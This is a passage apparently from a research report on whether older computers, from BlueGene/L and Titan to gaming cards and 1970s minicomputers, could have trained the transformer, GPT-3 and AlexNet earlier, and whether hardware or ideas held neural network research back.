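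Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $5 billion for a run of the same size and length is about 1/37 of this purchase price. Roughly half of the gap, in multiplicative terms, arises because they counted only the cards and implicitly assumed nearly twice the utilisation. Gaming cards were also cheaper for this purpose. A dollar bought about 19 times as much peak speed in a GTX 580 as in Titan, partly because Titan's speed is rated for 64-bit numbers and the card's for 32-bit. The GTX 580 ran 64-bit arithmetic at an eighth of its 32-bit speed.

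Number formats also complicate the comparison with the present, because the H100's speed is for 16-bit numbers. Part of the 114-fold fall in cost since 2012 therefore comes from using less precise arithmetic. Anyone training a model today benefits from that saving, but researchers first had to learn how to train with 16-bit numbers. The utilisation figure for Titan is uncertain as well. MIT FutureTech adopted 25 per cent after two language models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, judged it reasonable.

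### The transformer and GPT-3 on the same machines

None of these three estimates covers the transformer or GPT-3. The calculations for both below were made for this report and use the same division, with 25 per cent utilisation.

The transformer needed little computing power. Barnett estimates that training all the models for the 2017 paper, including the variants tested for comparison, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. BlueGene/L would have needed about 30 hours for this at peak speed, or five days at 25 per cent of peak. Japan's Earth Simulator, which had a peak of 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would have needed about 45 days at 25 per cent of peak. InternetNews' *IBM Grabs Top 3 on Supercomputing List* says that the Earth Simulator led five consecutive rankings before BlueGene/L overtook it in November 2004. The rankings appear twice a year, so the Earth Simulator was already in first place in mid-2002.

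The five-day figure is for the total and assumes that engineers could have kept all of BlueGene/L in use. Vaswani and colleagues used about 50,000 tokens in each training step, fewer than the machine had nodes. Running several models side by side would have been simpler, since operators could divide BlueGene/L into separate sections. On a sixteenth of the machine, the largest model would have taken about two weeks by Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, or six to seven weeks by the paper's own estimate. The experiments would then have taken weeks, which is still practical for a research project.

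AlexNet's two GTX 580s would have needed 146 days at peak speed and about 19 months at 25 per cent of peak. The larger transformer would not have fitted on one card, because its 213 million parameters take up 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bytes each and the card had three. Researchers could have divided the model between cards or used the smaller version, which had 65 million parameters and needed about one gigabyte.

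Twenty cards, which cost about $6,000 not counting the computers to hold them, would have run the same experiments in two months. A university laboratory could have afforded that in 2012. It would also have needed translated text. The paper's English-German models were trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs assembled for a 2014 competition, so researchers in 2012 would have had to use an earlier collection or gather their own.

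The machines of 2005 were far too slow to train GPT-3. Its training run of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken BlueGene/L 27 years at peak speed and 108 years at 25 per cent of peak. BlueGene/L's memory could easily have held the 2.8 terabytes that GPT-3 needed during training.

By November 2012 the top-ranked supercomputer, Titan, had a peak speed of 2.71 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *November 2012* (2012). Training GPT-3 would have taken 134 days at that speed, or about 18 months at a quarter of it. Titan's GPUs had six gigabytes of memory each, according to Lal Shimpi's *Titan Takes #1 Spot on Top500 List with 17.59 Petaflops in LINPACK* (2012), for a total of 112 terabytes, about 40 times what GPT-3 needs. The run would probably have gone faster in 32-bit arithmetic, since Titan's rated speed is for 64-bit numbers.

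Small shortcuts can change such estimates a great deal. With the published FLOP figure and 25 per cent utilisation, training GPT-3 on Sequoia, the second-fastest machine of November 2012, would take two years. The estimate falls to 57 days if its training compute is rounded down to 10²³ FLOP and Sequoia is assumed to run at peak speed.

GPT-3 looks more attainable with gaming cards. Training it in three months at 25 per cent utilisation would have taken about 102,000 GTX 580s. These would have cost about $31 million and made up between 3 and 4 per cent of the high-end cards sold in a year. They would have drawn about 45 megawatts at Titan's power use per GPU. The cluster would have been the largest GPU cluster in the world, more than five times the size of Titan. The total bill would have been well above $31 million, but a government or a large technology company could have paid it.

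### How far the dates move

The earliest date for the largest single machine depends on how long a training run is allowed to take. Training GPT-2 would have taken about three years on the Earth Simulator, running at 25 per cent of its peak speed. Engadget's *IBM's Blue Gene/L* (2005) reports that BlueGene/L's measured speed rose fourfold in the 12 months to October 2005, as IBM added more of the machine. Over that year, the training time for GPT-2 would have dropped from about 500 days to 126. GPT-2 would therefore have been feasible in 2004 if 18 months of training was acceptable, and in 2005 if the limit was about four months.

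The table below, another original calculation, is based on budgets. It uses the cost of computing on BlueGene/L in 2005, Titan in 2012 and rented H100s in 2026, and assumes that prices fell steadily between those years. For 10²¹ FLOP, those costs are about $24 million, $120,000 and $1,050 in 2026 dollars. As in MIT FutureTech's method, the buyer pays only for a share of each supercomputer's seven-year life.

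| Run | FLOP | Budget | Feasibility date | With ten times the budget | With a tenth of the budget, or a tenth of the utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the transformer paper's experiments | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $100,000 | 2008 | 2005 | 2011 |
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | $1 million | 2009 | 2006 | 2013 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $10 million | 2016 | 2011 | 2023 |
| A frontier model of 2026 | 10²⁶ | $1 billion | 2019 | 2013 | 2026 |

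Cutting utilisation tenfold has the same effect as cutting the budget tenfold, because either leaves the buyer with a tenth of the useful arithmetic. Utilisation can't rise tenfold from the assumed 25 per cent, so errors in that assumption are more likely to make the dates too early than too late.

A tenfold change moves the date by about three years if it falls before 2012 and about seven years if it falls later, because prices fell more slowly after 2012. Barnett cites an even slower rate for AI chips, whose speed per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so a tenfold gain takes nearly nine years. The price used for BlueGene/L is too high because it includes Purple, but halving it would bring the earlier dates forward by only about a year.

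The dates depend more on the assumption that a buyer could rent enough machines to finish in about three months. One large supercomputer would have been roughly enough for the transformer or GPT-2. GPT-3 would have needed about six supercomputers the size of Titan, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed about 1,900, which did not exist. A buyer who had to purchase the machines and had no other use for them would pay about 28 times as much, which would delay the dates that fall after 2012 by roughly a decade. Using gaming cards would make the dates earlier for runs small enough that the supply of cards was not a problem.

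For the transformer and GPT-2, every date in the table is at least six years before the actual publication, so the hardware would have sufficed earlier even if the estimates contain quite large errors. For GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, the dates run from 2011 to 2023, so whether the hardware was ready early depends on how much someone would have been willing to spend.

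## Rebuilding old networks with new methods, and new networks on old machines

Feasibility dates come from dividing one estimate by another, but some programmers have gone further and built the networks. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a small neural network from 1989 and trained it with methods from the following three decades, to measure how much those methods could have improved a network of that size. Others have run transformers on computers from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, which tests whether a modern design needs modern machines.

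### A digit reader from 1989 with modern methods

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network trained to read digits from envelopes. Karpathy believes this was the first practical application of a network whose parameters were all learned in training. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 grey images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using its graphics processor. The training run required about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and AlexNet's required some seven million times as much.

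Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection. With the 1989 method, his copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while the original had misread 102. He then added modern methods one at a time, keeping each one.

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test digits misread, of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
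| Cross-entropy, a different formula for measuring error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam training procedure | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, together with ReLU | 80 | 32 |

The main problem was that the network overfitted, memorising its training digits without learning enough about digits in general. After the first change it made no mistakes on the training images but misread more new ones than before. Shifting the images helps because the network is rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values (here a quarter) to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one value. Karpathy checked that neither ReLU alone nor longer training alone would have produced much of the gain.

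Together the changes removed about 60 per cent of the errors without increasing the time the network needed to read a digit, which matters for a machine that sorts mail. In a follow-up paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) ran a similar network on a signal-processing chip in a PC with a video camera, where it read 10 to 12 digits per second. Karpathy's improvements did lengthen training, which would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation.

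More data also helped. Trained on 50,000 images, about seven times the original number, the 1989 method misclassified 54 test digits. Adding the modern methods reduced that to 24. The modern methods alone helped more than the extra images alone, and they would not have required paying anyone to label data.

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Weight normalisation, another modern technique, gave no substantial gain. Residual connections and several other well-known inventions become useful only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

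The 60 per cent figure may be too high for the real postal digits. In their follow-up, Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of their network's misreadings to errors in segmentation, the step that cuts a zip code into separate digits, and another quarter to wrong labels. Better training can't correct a wrong label in the test set, and it may not help much when part of a digit is missing. The MNIST digits that Karpathy used probably have fewer such faults. A processed version of the postal images survives, with the same numbers of training and test digits, and an error rate of 2.5 per cent on it is considered excellent. Karpathy's improved network reached 1.6 per cent on the MNIST digits.

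### How much of this a researcher could have found in 1989

The changes removed 50 errors. Shifting the images, the simplest idea on the list, removed 29 of them. It relies only on the observation that a 7 moved slightly to the left is still a 7, and it requires no theory or special hardware. LeCun's group later trained networks on artificially distorted digits.

The switch to AdamW removed 15 errors. Adam dates from 2014, but Karpathy notes that the older training procedure can work very well when finely tuned. Some of the gain may also have come from weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters during training and which the AdamW software applies by default. Dropout, a 2012 technique that switches off parts of a network during training, removed 11 errors. It is harder to say whether anyone would have thought of it in 1989, when networks were so small that this would have looked wasteful.

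A patient researcher in 1989 could therefore probably have achieved more than half of the improvement. The split is rough, because the effect of each change depends on which others are already in place. Cross-entropy, for instance, made the results slightly worse when Karpathy introduced it but may have contributed to the later gains.

The researcher would have needed patience to try things out. On the 1989 workstation, the four training runs in Karpathy's sequence would have taken about 24 days, even if every idea had worked the first time. A hundred trials, each as long as the longest run, would have taken nearly three years on one workstation, compared with less than nine hours on Karpathy's laptop. A laboratory with ten workstations could have done them in three and a half months, so the search was possible, but it would have been slow and fairly expensive for a digit reader.

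LeCun's group was also making progress by testing other ideas on the machines it had. Within the same year, it used a method for deleting the least useful parameters to produce a network with only a quarter as many. Karpathy's experiment shows that further gains were possible at that size, and a longer effort might have found more than Karpathy did. But the experiment can't show how long the group would have needed to find them. It is also unclear whether a better digit reader would have led to AlexNet sooner, since that project used far larger images and networks.

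### A transformer trained on a minicomputer

In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll describes how to train a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The task is to reverse a sequence of eight digits. An ordinary program can do this in a few lines, but the network has to learn from examples that each digit's destination depends on its position, not its value. Attention handles this kind of problem well.

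The network has a single layer and 1,216 parameters. It leaves out some parts of the full design that this task doesn't need, such as the feed-forward layers, which transform the information attention has gathered at each position. Fitting training into 32 kilobytes of memory still took some ingenuity, because the computer has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic.

Dbrll used fixed-point arithmetic, in which whole numbers stand for fractions. In the forward pass the unit is 1/256, so the machine stores 1.5 as 384. The backward pass deals with much smaller quantities and uses units of 1/32,768. A third copy of each parameter, in 32 bits, accumulates the adjustments, so that many tiny changes can add up instead of disappearing in rounding. With these formats, the machine needs only one shift instruction to restore the right scale after multiplying a number from the forward pass by one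 from the backward pass.

Attention also requires exponentials, which would be slow to calculate on such a machine. Dbrll stored 256 precomputed values in a lookup table, so each exponential takes one memory read. Adam would have tripled the memory needed for the parameters, so dbrll used the simplest training procedure and set the learning rate for each part of the network by hand. The finished program and its data occupy 19.2 kilobytes.

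These choices greatly reduced the running time. The first version, written in Fortran, took 15 seconds per training step and needed 1,500 steps, or about six and a half hours. Adjusting the step sizes reduced this to 600 steps and an estimated two and a half hours. The final version, written in assembly language, took less than a second per step and learned the task in about 350 steps. After 5.5 minutes of training, the network reversed all ten test sequences correctly.

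This training run on a real machine shows that a transformer can learn something without modern chips. But the run involves only roughly 20 million arithmetic operations. At the same speed, training the 2017 transformer would take nearly four million years.

Besides knowing that attention works, Dbrll had help that no programmer in the 1970s could have had. Dbrll used a modern computer to run the prototypes, generate the lookup tables and flag numbers that went out of range, and used AI tools to help with the algorithms. Someone working only on a PDP-11 would have had to find the right step sizes through runs lasting hours, on a machine that other people were waiting to use.

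### Training a model and running a finished one

Several similar projects have attracted attention, but only some of them involve training on the old machine.

SeanFDZ's *MacMind* is a transformer with the same number of parameters as dbrll's, written in HyperTalk, Apple's 1987 scripting language for making interactive stacks of cards. On a Macintosh SE/30, it learned to rearrange eight digits according to a fixed rule, the first step of a well-known algorithm for analysing signals. Training took about 1,000 steps of several seconds each and ran overnight. The Macintosh was newer than the PDP-11 but took far longer, largely because HyperTalk interprets every instruction as it runs, which shows how much an old computer's performance depends on how well it is programmed.

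The Commodore 64 project ran a transformer that had been trained elsewhere. The model has about 25,000 parameters and takes about a minute to produce each token on the 1 MHz computer. In adunk's discussion thread *Soul Player C64*, a user reported typing "hey" and receiving "HELLO! RE SOUNDS ME. MEFUL!" Another commenter expected better predictions from a much simpler program that chooses the next word from counts of short word sequences.

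The language models that EXO Labs ran on a Pentium II also came from elsewhere.

| Project | Machine | Parameters | Trained on the old machine? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTN/11 | PDP-11/34A | 1,216 | Yes, in 5.5 minutes | Reverses eight digits |
| MacMind | Macintosh SE/30 | 1,216 | Yes, overnight | Rearranges eight digits |
| Soul Player C64 | Commodore 64 | about 25,000 | No | Produces mostly broken phrases |
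| Llama on Windows 98 | Pentium II | 260,000 and 15 million | No | Generates short stories |

The distinction between training a model and running it matters because training takes far more computation. Each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training, and the model has to process millions of tokens before it produces anything worth reading.

The Pentium II could probably have trained the smaller of its two models. EXO Labs' speed of 39 tokens per second implies about 20 million FLOP/s. At that rate, training would have taken about five days with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, or about three months with 100 million tokens. It would have needed only about 4 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory. Training the larger model, with 15 million parameters, would have taken about 28 years by the same rule of thumb.

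In 2002, the Earth Simulator supercomputer could in theory have trained the larger model in under an hour, running at a quarter of its peak speed. A research institution could have built a small story generator by then, if anyone had known how and wanted to.

### "Held back by ideas"

Rahen, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, concluded from the Pentium II project that "we weren't held back by hardware, we were held back by ideas." Rahen argued that researchers could have developed language models for narrow uses, such as completing text or summarising technical documents, decades earlier if they had not been so committed to rule-based AI, but did not suggest that such models could compete with GPT-4.

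Another commenter, alganet, asked who would have trained the model. Alganet scaled down from the resources used for Llama 3 and estimated that training a 300,000-parameter model would have required about 100 gigabytes of memory and a full year. This estimate is far too high. Llama 3's developers used many chips mainly because the model was large and they wanted it soon, and neither reason applies to a model this small. Rahen was right, at least, that 1990s hardware could have trained it.

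Alganet's other, better evidence comes from a later paper by LeCun's group about LeNet-5, a digit reader several times larger than the 1989 network. The group wrote that in 1989 such a network would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, and "was therefore not even considered." Waiting a few weeks is tolerable for one run but discouraging for researchers who expect to need dozens. The group's account concerns only one network, but it is direct evidence from the period that computing power and data affected which designs researchers considered, evidence of a kind missing from the retro projects.

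A commenter in the Commodore 64 discussion made a more careful version of rahen's argument, writing that if such machines could produce useful output, or better still train a capable model, the field may have "left a lot of progress on the table." Neither has happened so far. The two models trained on old machines rearrange eight digits, and the models that produce text were trained on modern computers.

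The usefulness of a small transformer would also have depended on the alternatives. A laboratory in the 1980s or 1990s that wanted to complete words or classify documents could use simpler statistical methods, which ran faster on the same machines. Mobile phones suggested words long before they could run a neural language model. To attract interest, a small transformer would have had to beat these methods while running on computers people could afford, and none of the old-machine projects tested whether it could.

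Karpathy compared a transformer directly with the 1989 convolutional network at small scale, though on images. His miniature vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, had about as many parameters and used about as much arithmetic per image as the 1989 network, but it did not perform as well. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 1989 and tried it on zip codes might reasonably have abandoned it.

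## Neural networks before 2012: ideas that waited for faster chips

For most of the half-century before AlexNet, few AI researchers studied neural networks, and many of those who did blamed slow computers for the networks' limited success. MIT FutureTech builds on such complaints in arguing that hardware held AI back for 70 years. AlexNet is a good test of that argument because most of its parts were old by 2012.

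### The case that hardware was the limit

The argument has four steps:

1. Many of the essential ideas existed decades before anyone could use them. Besides Shannon's work on predicting text and Rosenblatt's perceptron, there were Rosenblatt's discussion of deep networks in 1962 and several early versions of backpropagation, the calculation behind the backward pass.
2. Researchers complained about slow machines at the time. Widrow and Lehr, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, observed in 1990 that most people simulated neural networks on serial computers, whose limited speed kept the networks small.
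3. More computing power would have brought the missing ideas sooner, because good results would have shown which methods deserved attention.
4. Training data also depends on cheap hardware. Web text exists because huge numbers of people own computers, and turning printed books into text requires character-recognition software, which itself improves with computing power.

The history of Shannon's proposal fits this account. Forty years passed before IBM built Candide, a 1988 translation system that learned from the digitised proceedings of the Canadian parliament. That collection was only just large enough for a model that counted short word sequences. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a recurrent network.

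The argument depends most on its third step. Without it, the history shows only that some ideas came early, and others may have come late for reasons unrelated to hardware. Backpropagation is a useful check because researchers discovered it repeatedly.

### The repeated discovery of backpropagation

By 1960, control engineers were using a precursor of backpropagation to work out how best to steer a system over time. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) credits Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, with first publishing the modern method in 1970. Paul Werbos developed it for neural networks in the early 1970s but struggled for about a decade to get it published. David Rumelhart reinvented it around 1982, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each did so in 1985. A 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

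Slow computers don't explain why researchers in the early 1960s missed backpropagation. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* describes how Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single artificial neurons by small corrections, then spent years failing to train networks with two adjustable layers. Their neurons switched abruptly from one output to another at a threshold. A slight change to a parameter usually leaves such an output unchanged, so the backward pass gives no direction for adjusting the parameter. Replacing the abrupt switch with a smooth curve solves the problem.

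Widrow later said that they "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, and that nobody knew about smooth neurons then. Yet Rosenblatt's 1962 book included neurons with continuous outputs. As late as 1988, Winter and Widrow's *MADALINE RULE II* presented a training method for networks of abrupt neurons, which backpropagation could not train. Widrow's 1990 remark supports the hardware argument, but he blamed the failures of the 1960s on a missing idea. Faster computers might have allowed more experiments, but they would not have made the old neurons trainable by backpropagation.

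Even researchers who knew about backpropagation were sometimes slow to try it. When Rumelhart described it to Hinton, Hinton objected that training would get stuck in local minima, where no small change to the parameters helps although better settings exist elsewhere. Hinton then spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines, another kind of network, before returning to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. He asked ten students to program it, but none agreed, partly because they thought its neurons were biologically unrealistic. Terrence Sejnowski tried it in 1983 and quickly found that it was about ten times faster than Boltzmann machines.

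Liu suggests that cheap computing would have shown the pioneers that local minima are seldom a serious problem in large networks. This supports the third step of the hardware argument, but Liu thinks bad luck and mistaken beliefs about neurons are more likely explanations for the delay. This evidence suggests that ideas rather than computing power held back the discovery. An earlier discovery might not have mattered much, though, since computing in 1970 cost about 1,000 times as much as in 1985, by Schmidhuber's estimate.

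### Hinton's list of what had gone wrong

By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. They preferred support vector machines, which took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. In a recorded lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said neural networks had disappointed because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the deep networks people tried were too small and started from badly chosen parameters.

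Course slides from the University of Waterloo attribute a harsher list to Hinton: the data were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and the networks used "the wrong type of non-linearity", meaning the function each neuron applies to its sum. The multipliers depend on the starting date. Judging by its three-day training run, LeCun's 1989 workstation ran at about 230,000 FLOP/s, while AlexNet's two graphics cards sustained about 10¹², about four million times as much. "Thousands" probably refers to the late 1990s.

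Fixing the last two faults on the Waterloo list, bad starting parameters and the wrong function, did not require new chips. Many networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the training signal by that slope and by a parameter. In a chain of ten such neurons with parameters of 1, less than a millionth of the signal gets through, and smaller parameters let even less through. Researchers could have started with larger random values or used ReLU, whose slope is 1 for any positive input.

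The *Dive into Deep Learning* textbook chapter "Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)" accepts that the chips of the 1990s were too weak and the datasets too small. But it adds that researchers also lacked good methods for initializing parameters, better training procedures, activation functions such as ReLU and effective ways to prevent overfitting. This is a serious objection to the hardware argument. A good test of how much these techniques mattered would be a deep network that used faster chips but lacked most of them.

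### Old methods on a gaming card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained networks on the MNIST digits with ordinary backpropagation. The neurons used an S-shaped function with settings from 1998, and the starting parameters were drawn at random from a fixed, narrow range. The networks weren't convolutional, and the best had five layers between input and output and 12 million parameters.

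Cireşan and colleagues' network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record, which was set by a more complicated method. Training took 114.5 hours on one GTX 280 gaming card. The card sped up training about 40 times, so an ordinary processor of the time would have needed more than six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

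One important ingredient was a fairly recent technique, from 2003, that distorts images to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. The group used it to distort all 60,000 training images afresh before every pass. Without these distortions, a network of this size might have memorised the digits. A network with nine hidden layers misread 44 digits, so the old methods may also have had trouble with greater depth, though that network had fewer parameters too.

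The experiment still undermines a belief that had guided the field. Many researchers thought deep networks needed pretraining, one layer at a time and without labels, before backpropagation could work. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether plain deep networks really failed or just needed longer training, and noted that finding out might take weeks or months on a normal computer. A weaker test would have taken only days. Their networks got below 1 per cent error in under two hours on the graphics card, or about three days on a processor, so anyone with a good PC could have learned that deep networks did not fail outright. But a simpler network had already reached 0.70 per cent in 2003, so the result would have attracted little attention.

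The group then turned to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three image collections, again with simple backpropagation. In August 2011 the group's system won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56 per cent, compared with an average of 1.16 per cent for people.

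In his anniversary essay *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) counts four contests that this network won before AlexNet's victory. He argues that ReLU and dropout helped AlexNet but were "not really required to win vision contests", and that what mattered was using GPUs to speed up known methods. Schmidhuber led the group and has an interest in its place in history. The victories are still strong evidence that old designs could beat their rivals once they ran fast enough. They do not show that the same network would have won the ImageNet contest, which it did not enter.

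### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet had eight layers, only one more than a network LeCun described in 1998, but it had 60 million parameters, while the earlier network had 60,000. The table's dates come from Schmidhuber for the methods and from Understanding AI for ImageNet.

| Part of AlexNet | Earlier form | What changed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1979, and with backpropagation from 1987 | Far larger networks |
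| Backpropagation | 1970 | Very little |
| ReLU | 1969 | Use in a large image network |
| Dropout | A related method from 1990 | The version AlexNet used |
| Training on GPUs | 2004, for small networks | Much faster code and cards |
| ImageNet | 2009 | A deep network entered its contest |

A decade earlier, the Earth Simulator could have completed AlexNet's training run in about 13 hours at a quarter of its peak speed. University laboratories had far less computing power. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that a processor from AlexNet's own time would have needed well over a month. Cireşan and colleagues describe processors of the late 1990s as at least 20 times slower, so one run would have taken about two years or more, too long for anyone to develop a network that way.

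Researchers also lacked a large set of labelled images. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton calculated that labelling ImageNet with student help would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk cut this to two years. This partly supports the claim that large datasets follow from cheap hardware, since both the photographs and the paid workers came through the internet. But people still had to do the labelling, and the project depended on a new way of hiring them and on Li's willingness to ignore colleagues who thought the collection was absurdly large.

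From 2009, the data, the programmable graphics cards and nearly all the methods were available. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. Downloads of CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its cards for general computing, peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group trained a speech network with CUDA in 2009, and Hinton told an audience of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, but few did.

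More or faster thinking could therefore have brought AlexNet forward by perhaps two or three years. It would have helped much less before 2009, unless researchers had also produced the training images. The hardware argument holds up well for the decade before 2009 in laboratories with ordinary budgets.

Even the hardware gain depended partly on ideas, because someone had to see that gaming cards suited neural networks and write the software. Until 2007, programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Computing power per euro grew 100 to 1,000 times per decade, according to Cireşan and colleagues, so a 40-fold speed-up was equivalent to five to eight years of ordinary progress. Anyone willing to do the programming could get part of that gain.

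### The hardware lottery and the Bitter Lesson

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example of an idea that lost at first and won later. They consist largely of matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. Ordinary processors are slower at this work because they carry out instructions more or less in sequence and lose time moving data to and from memory.

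Researchers had pointed out the need for parallel machines in the early 1980s. But many of the specialised machines that companies and laboratories built were suited to logic programming, and later neural network chips had no mass market to fund further versions. Video games created a mass market for GPUs, which happened to suit neural networks. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with another group's project a year later, which did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

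This refines the hardware argument, in which progress means cheaper operations. Cheap operations are of little use if the chip is badly suited to the method. So different chips, and not only faster ones, could have relieved the shortage before 2012. Building them would have been expensive, as a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) similarly argues that researchers today should influence chip design and develop methods for hardware that isn't yet widely available.

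The hardware lottery is much harder to demonstrate for ideas that have not succeeded. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Capsule networks might have succeeded on other chips, or they might simply be worse, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model what would have happened on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that existing chips run well.

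In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods able to use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. Built-in knowledge helps at first, so researchers keep choosing it, but the gains level off. Rumelhart made this choice even though backpropagation was his own invention. When he and a colleague built a network to form the past tense of verbs, they designed the input features by hand so that they could avoid backpropagation.

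The pattern Sutton describes matches gwern's account of how methods that need scale do worse than others on small machines, but it gives little evidence of how early the change could have come. The general methods that won were ideas that somebody had to find, and many other general methods never worked. Sutton also treats computing power as a single growing resource, but Hooker argues that the chips companies choose to build help determine which methods can use it.

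## The transformer: whether its advantage would have shown on earlier machines

The transformer looks like an advance that could have come sooner. It is made of simple parts (matrix multiplications, weighted averages and a few standard functions). Translation systems had used attention since 2014, three years before Vaswani and colleagues built a whole network around it. Suitable hardware also existed, since about 20 gaming graphics cards from 2012 could have run all the experiments in their paper in two months.

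This argument shows that people could have built a transformer early, but not that they would have kept working on it. Researchers seldom train a new design for two months on 20 cards before trying it on a small problem, on whatever computer they have, and comparing it with the method they already use. Karpathy's miniature vision transformer did worse than the 1989 convolutional network in a comparison of this kind. If a small text transformer had also done worse than an LSTM, or only slightly better, researchers with early machines would have had little reason to continue.

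Earlier researchers would also have needed to think of the design. *You Could Have Invented Transformers*, an essay on gwern's website, calls self-attention, in which every token weighs the relevance of every other token in the same text, the trickiest step and not obvious. If somebody had taken that step in 2005 or 2012, the advantage they saw, if any, would have depended on the size of their experiment and the kind of chip they used.

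### Parallel and serial machines

An LSTM processes one token at a time, so a passage of 128 tokens takes 128 successive steps. A GPU can use some of its idle capacity by processing many passages at once, but each passage's 128 steps must still run one after another.

A transformer layer takes the same number of sequential steps however long the passage is. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the design's key benefit.

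An ordinary processor gains much less from parallelism, because its training time depends mainly on the total number of operations, not on how many could run together. The transformer would therefore have been much less appealing to a researcher with a desktop computer in 2005 than to one with a GTX 580 in 2012. In Hooker's terms, the transformer won the hardware lottery, because cheap parallel chips were already on sale when it appeared.

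Attention also adds work. The network compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this overhead makes the transformer impractical at low levels of compute, but for short passages it is quite small. Let *d* be the width of the network, meaning the number of values it holds for each token, and *n* the number of tokens in the passage. In the forward pass, a standard layer's parameters require about 24*d*² FLOP per token. Comparing the token with *n* others and averaging their contents requires another 4*nd*. Hence:

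extra work for attention ÷ other work in the layer = *n* ÷ 6*d*

With a width of 256, attention adds about 8 per cent to the computation for 128 tokens and two-thirds for 1,024. This overhead would therefore have discouraged early work on long documents much more than work on single sentences. A small transformer may also be at a disadvantage because it has to learn from examples which positions to attend to, whereas an LSTM is built on the assumption that word order matters.

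### How the gain grows with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage at several sizes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If an LSTM trained with compute C reaches a certain error, and a transformer reaches the same error with an eighth of C, the gain at C is 8, though it may differ at other values of C.

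They first tested whether the transformer needed its later refinements. Starting with a modern transformer of about 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed.

| Refinement | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalising values (keeping them in a steady range) before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
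| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for reducing the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the individual estimates suggests a combined gain of a factor of 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all the refinements together, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare the individual tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than in a Model T because the parts no longer fit. At this size, a transformer with the features of 2017 was nearly as good as a modern one, so an early inventor would not have needed another eight years of improvements.

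The next experiments compared transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, all trained on the same collection of web text. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) separately for each design, trying eight values at each of 11 widths.

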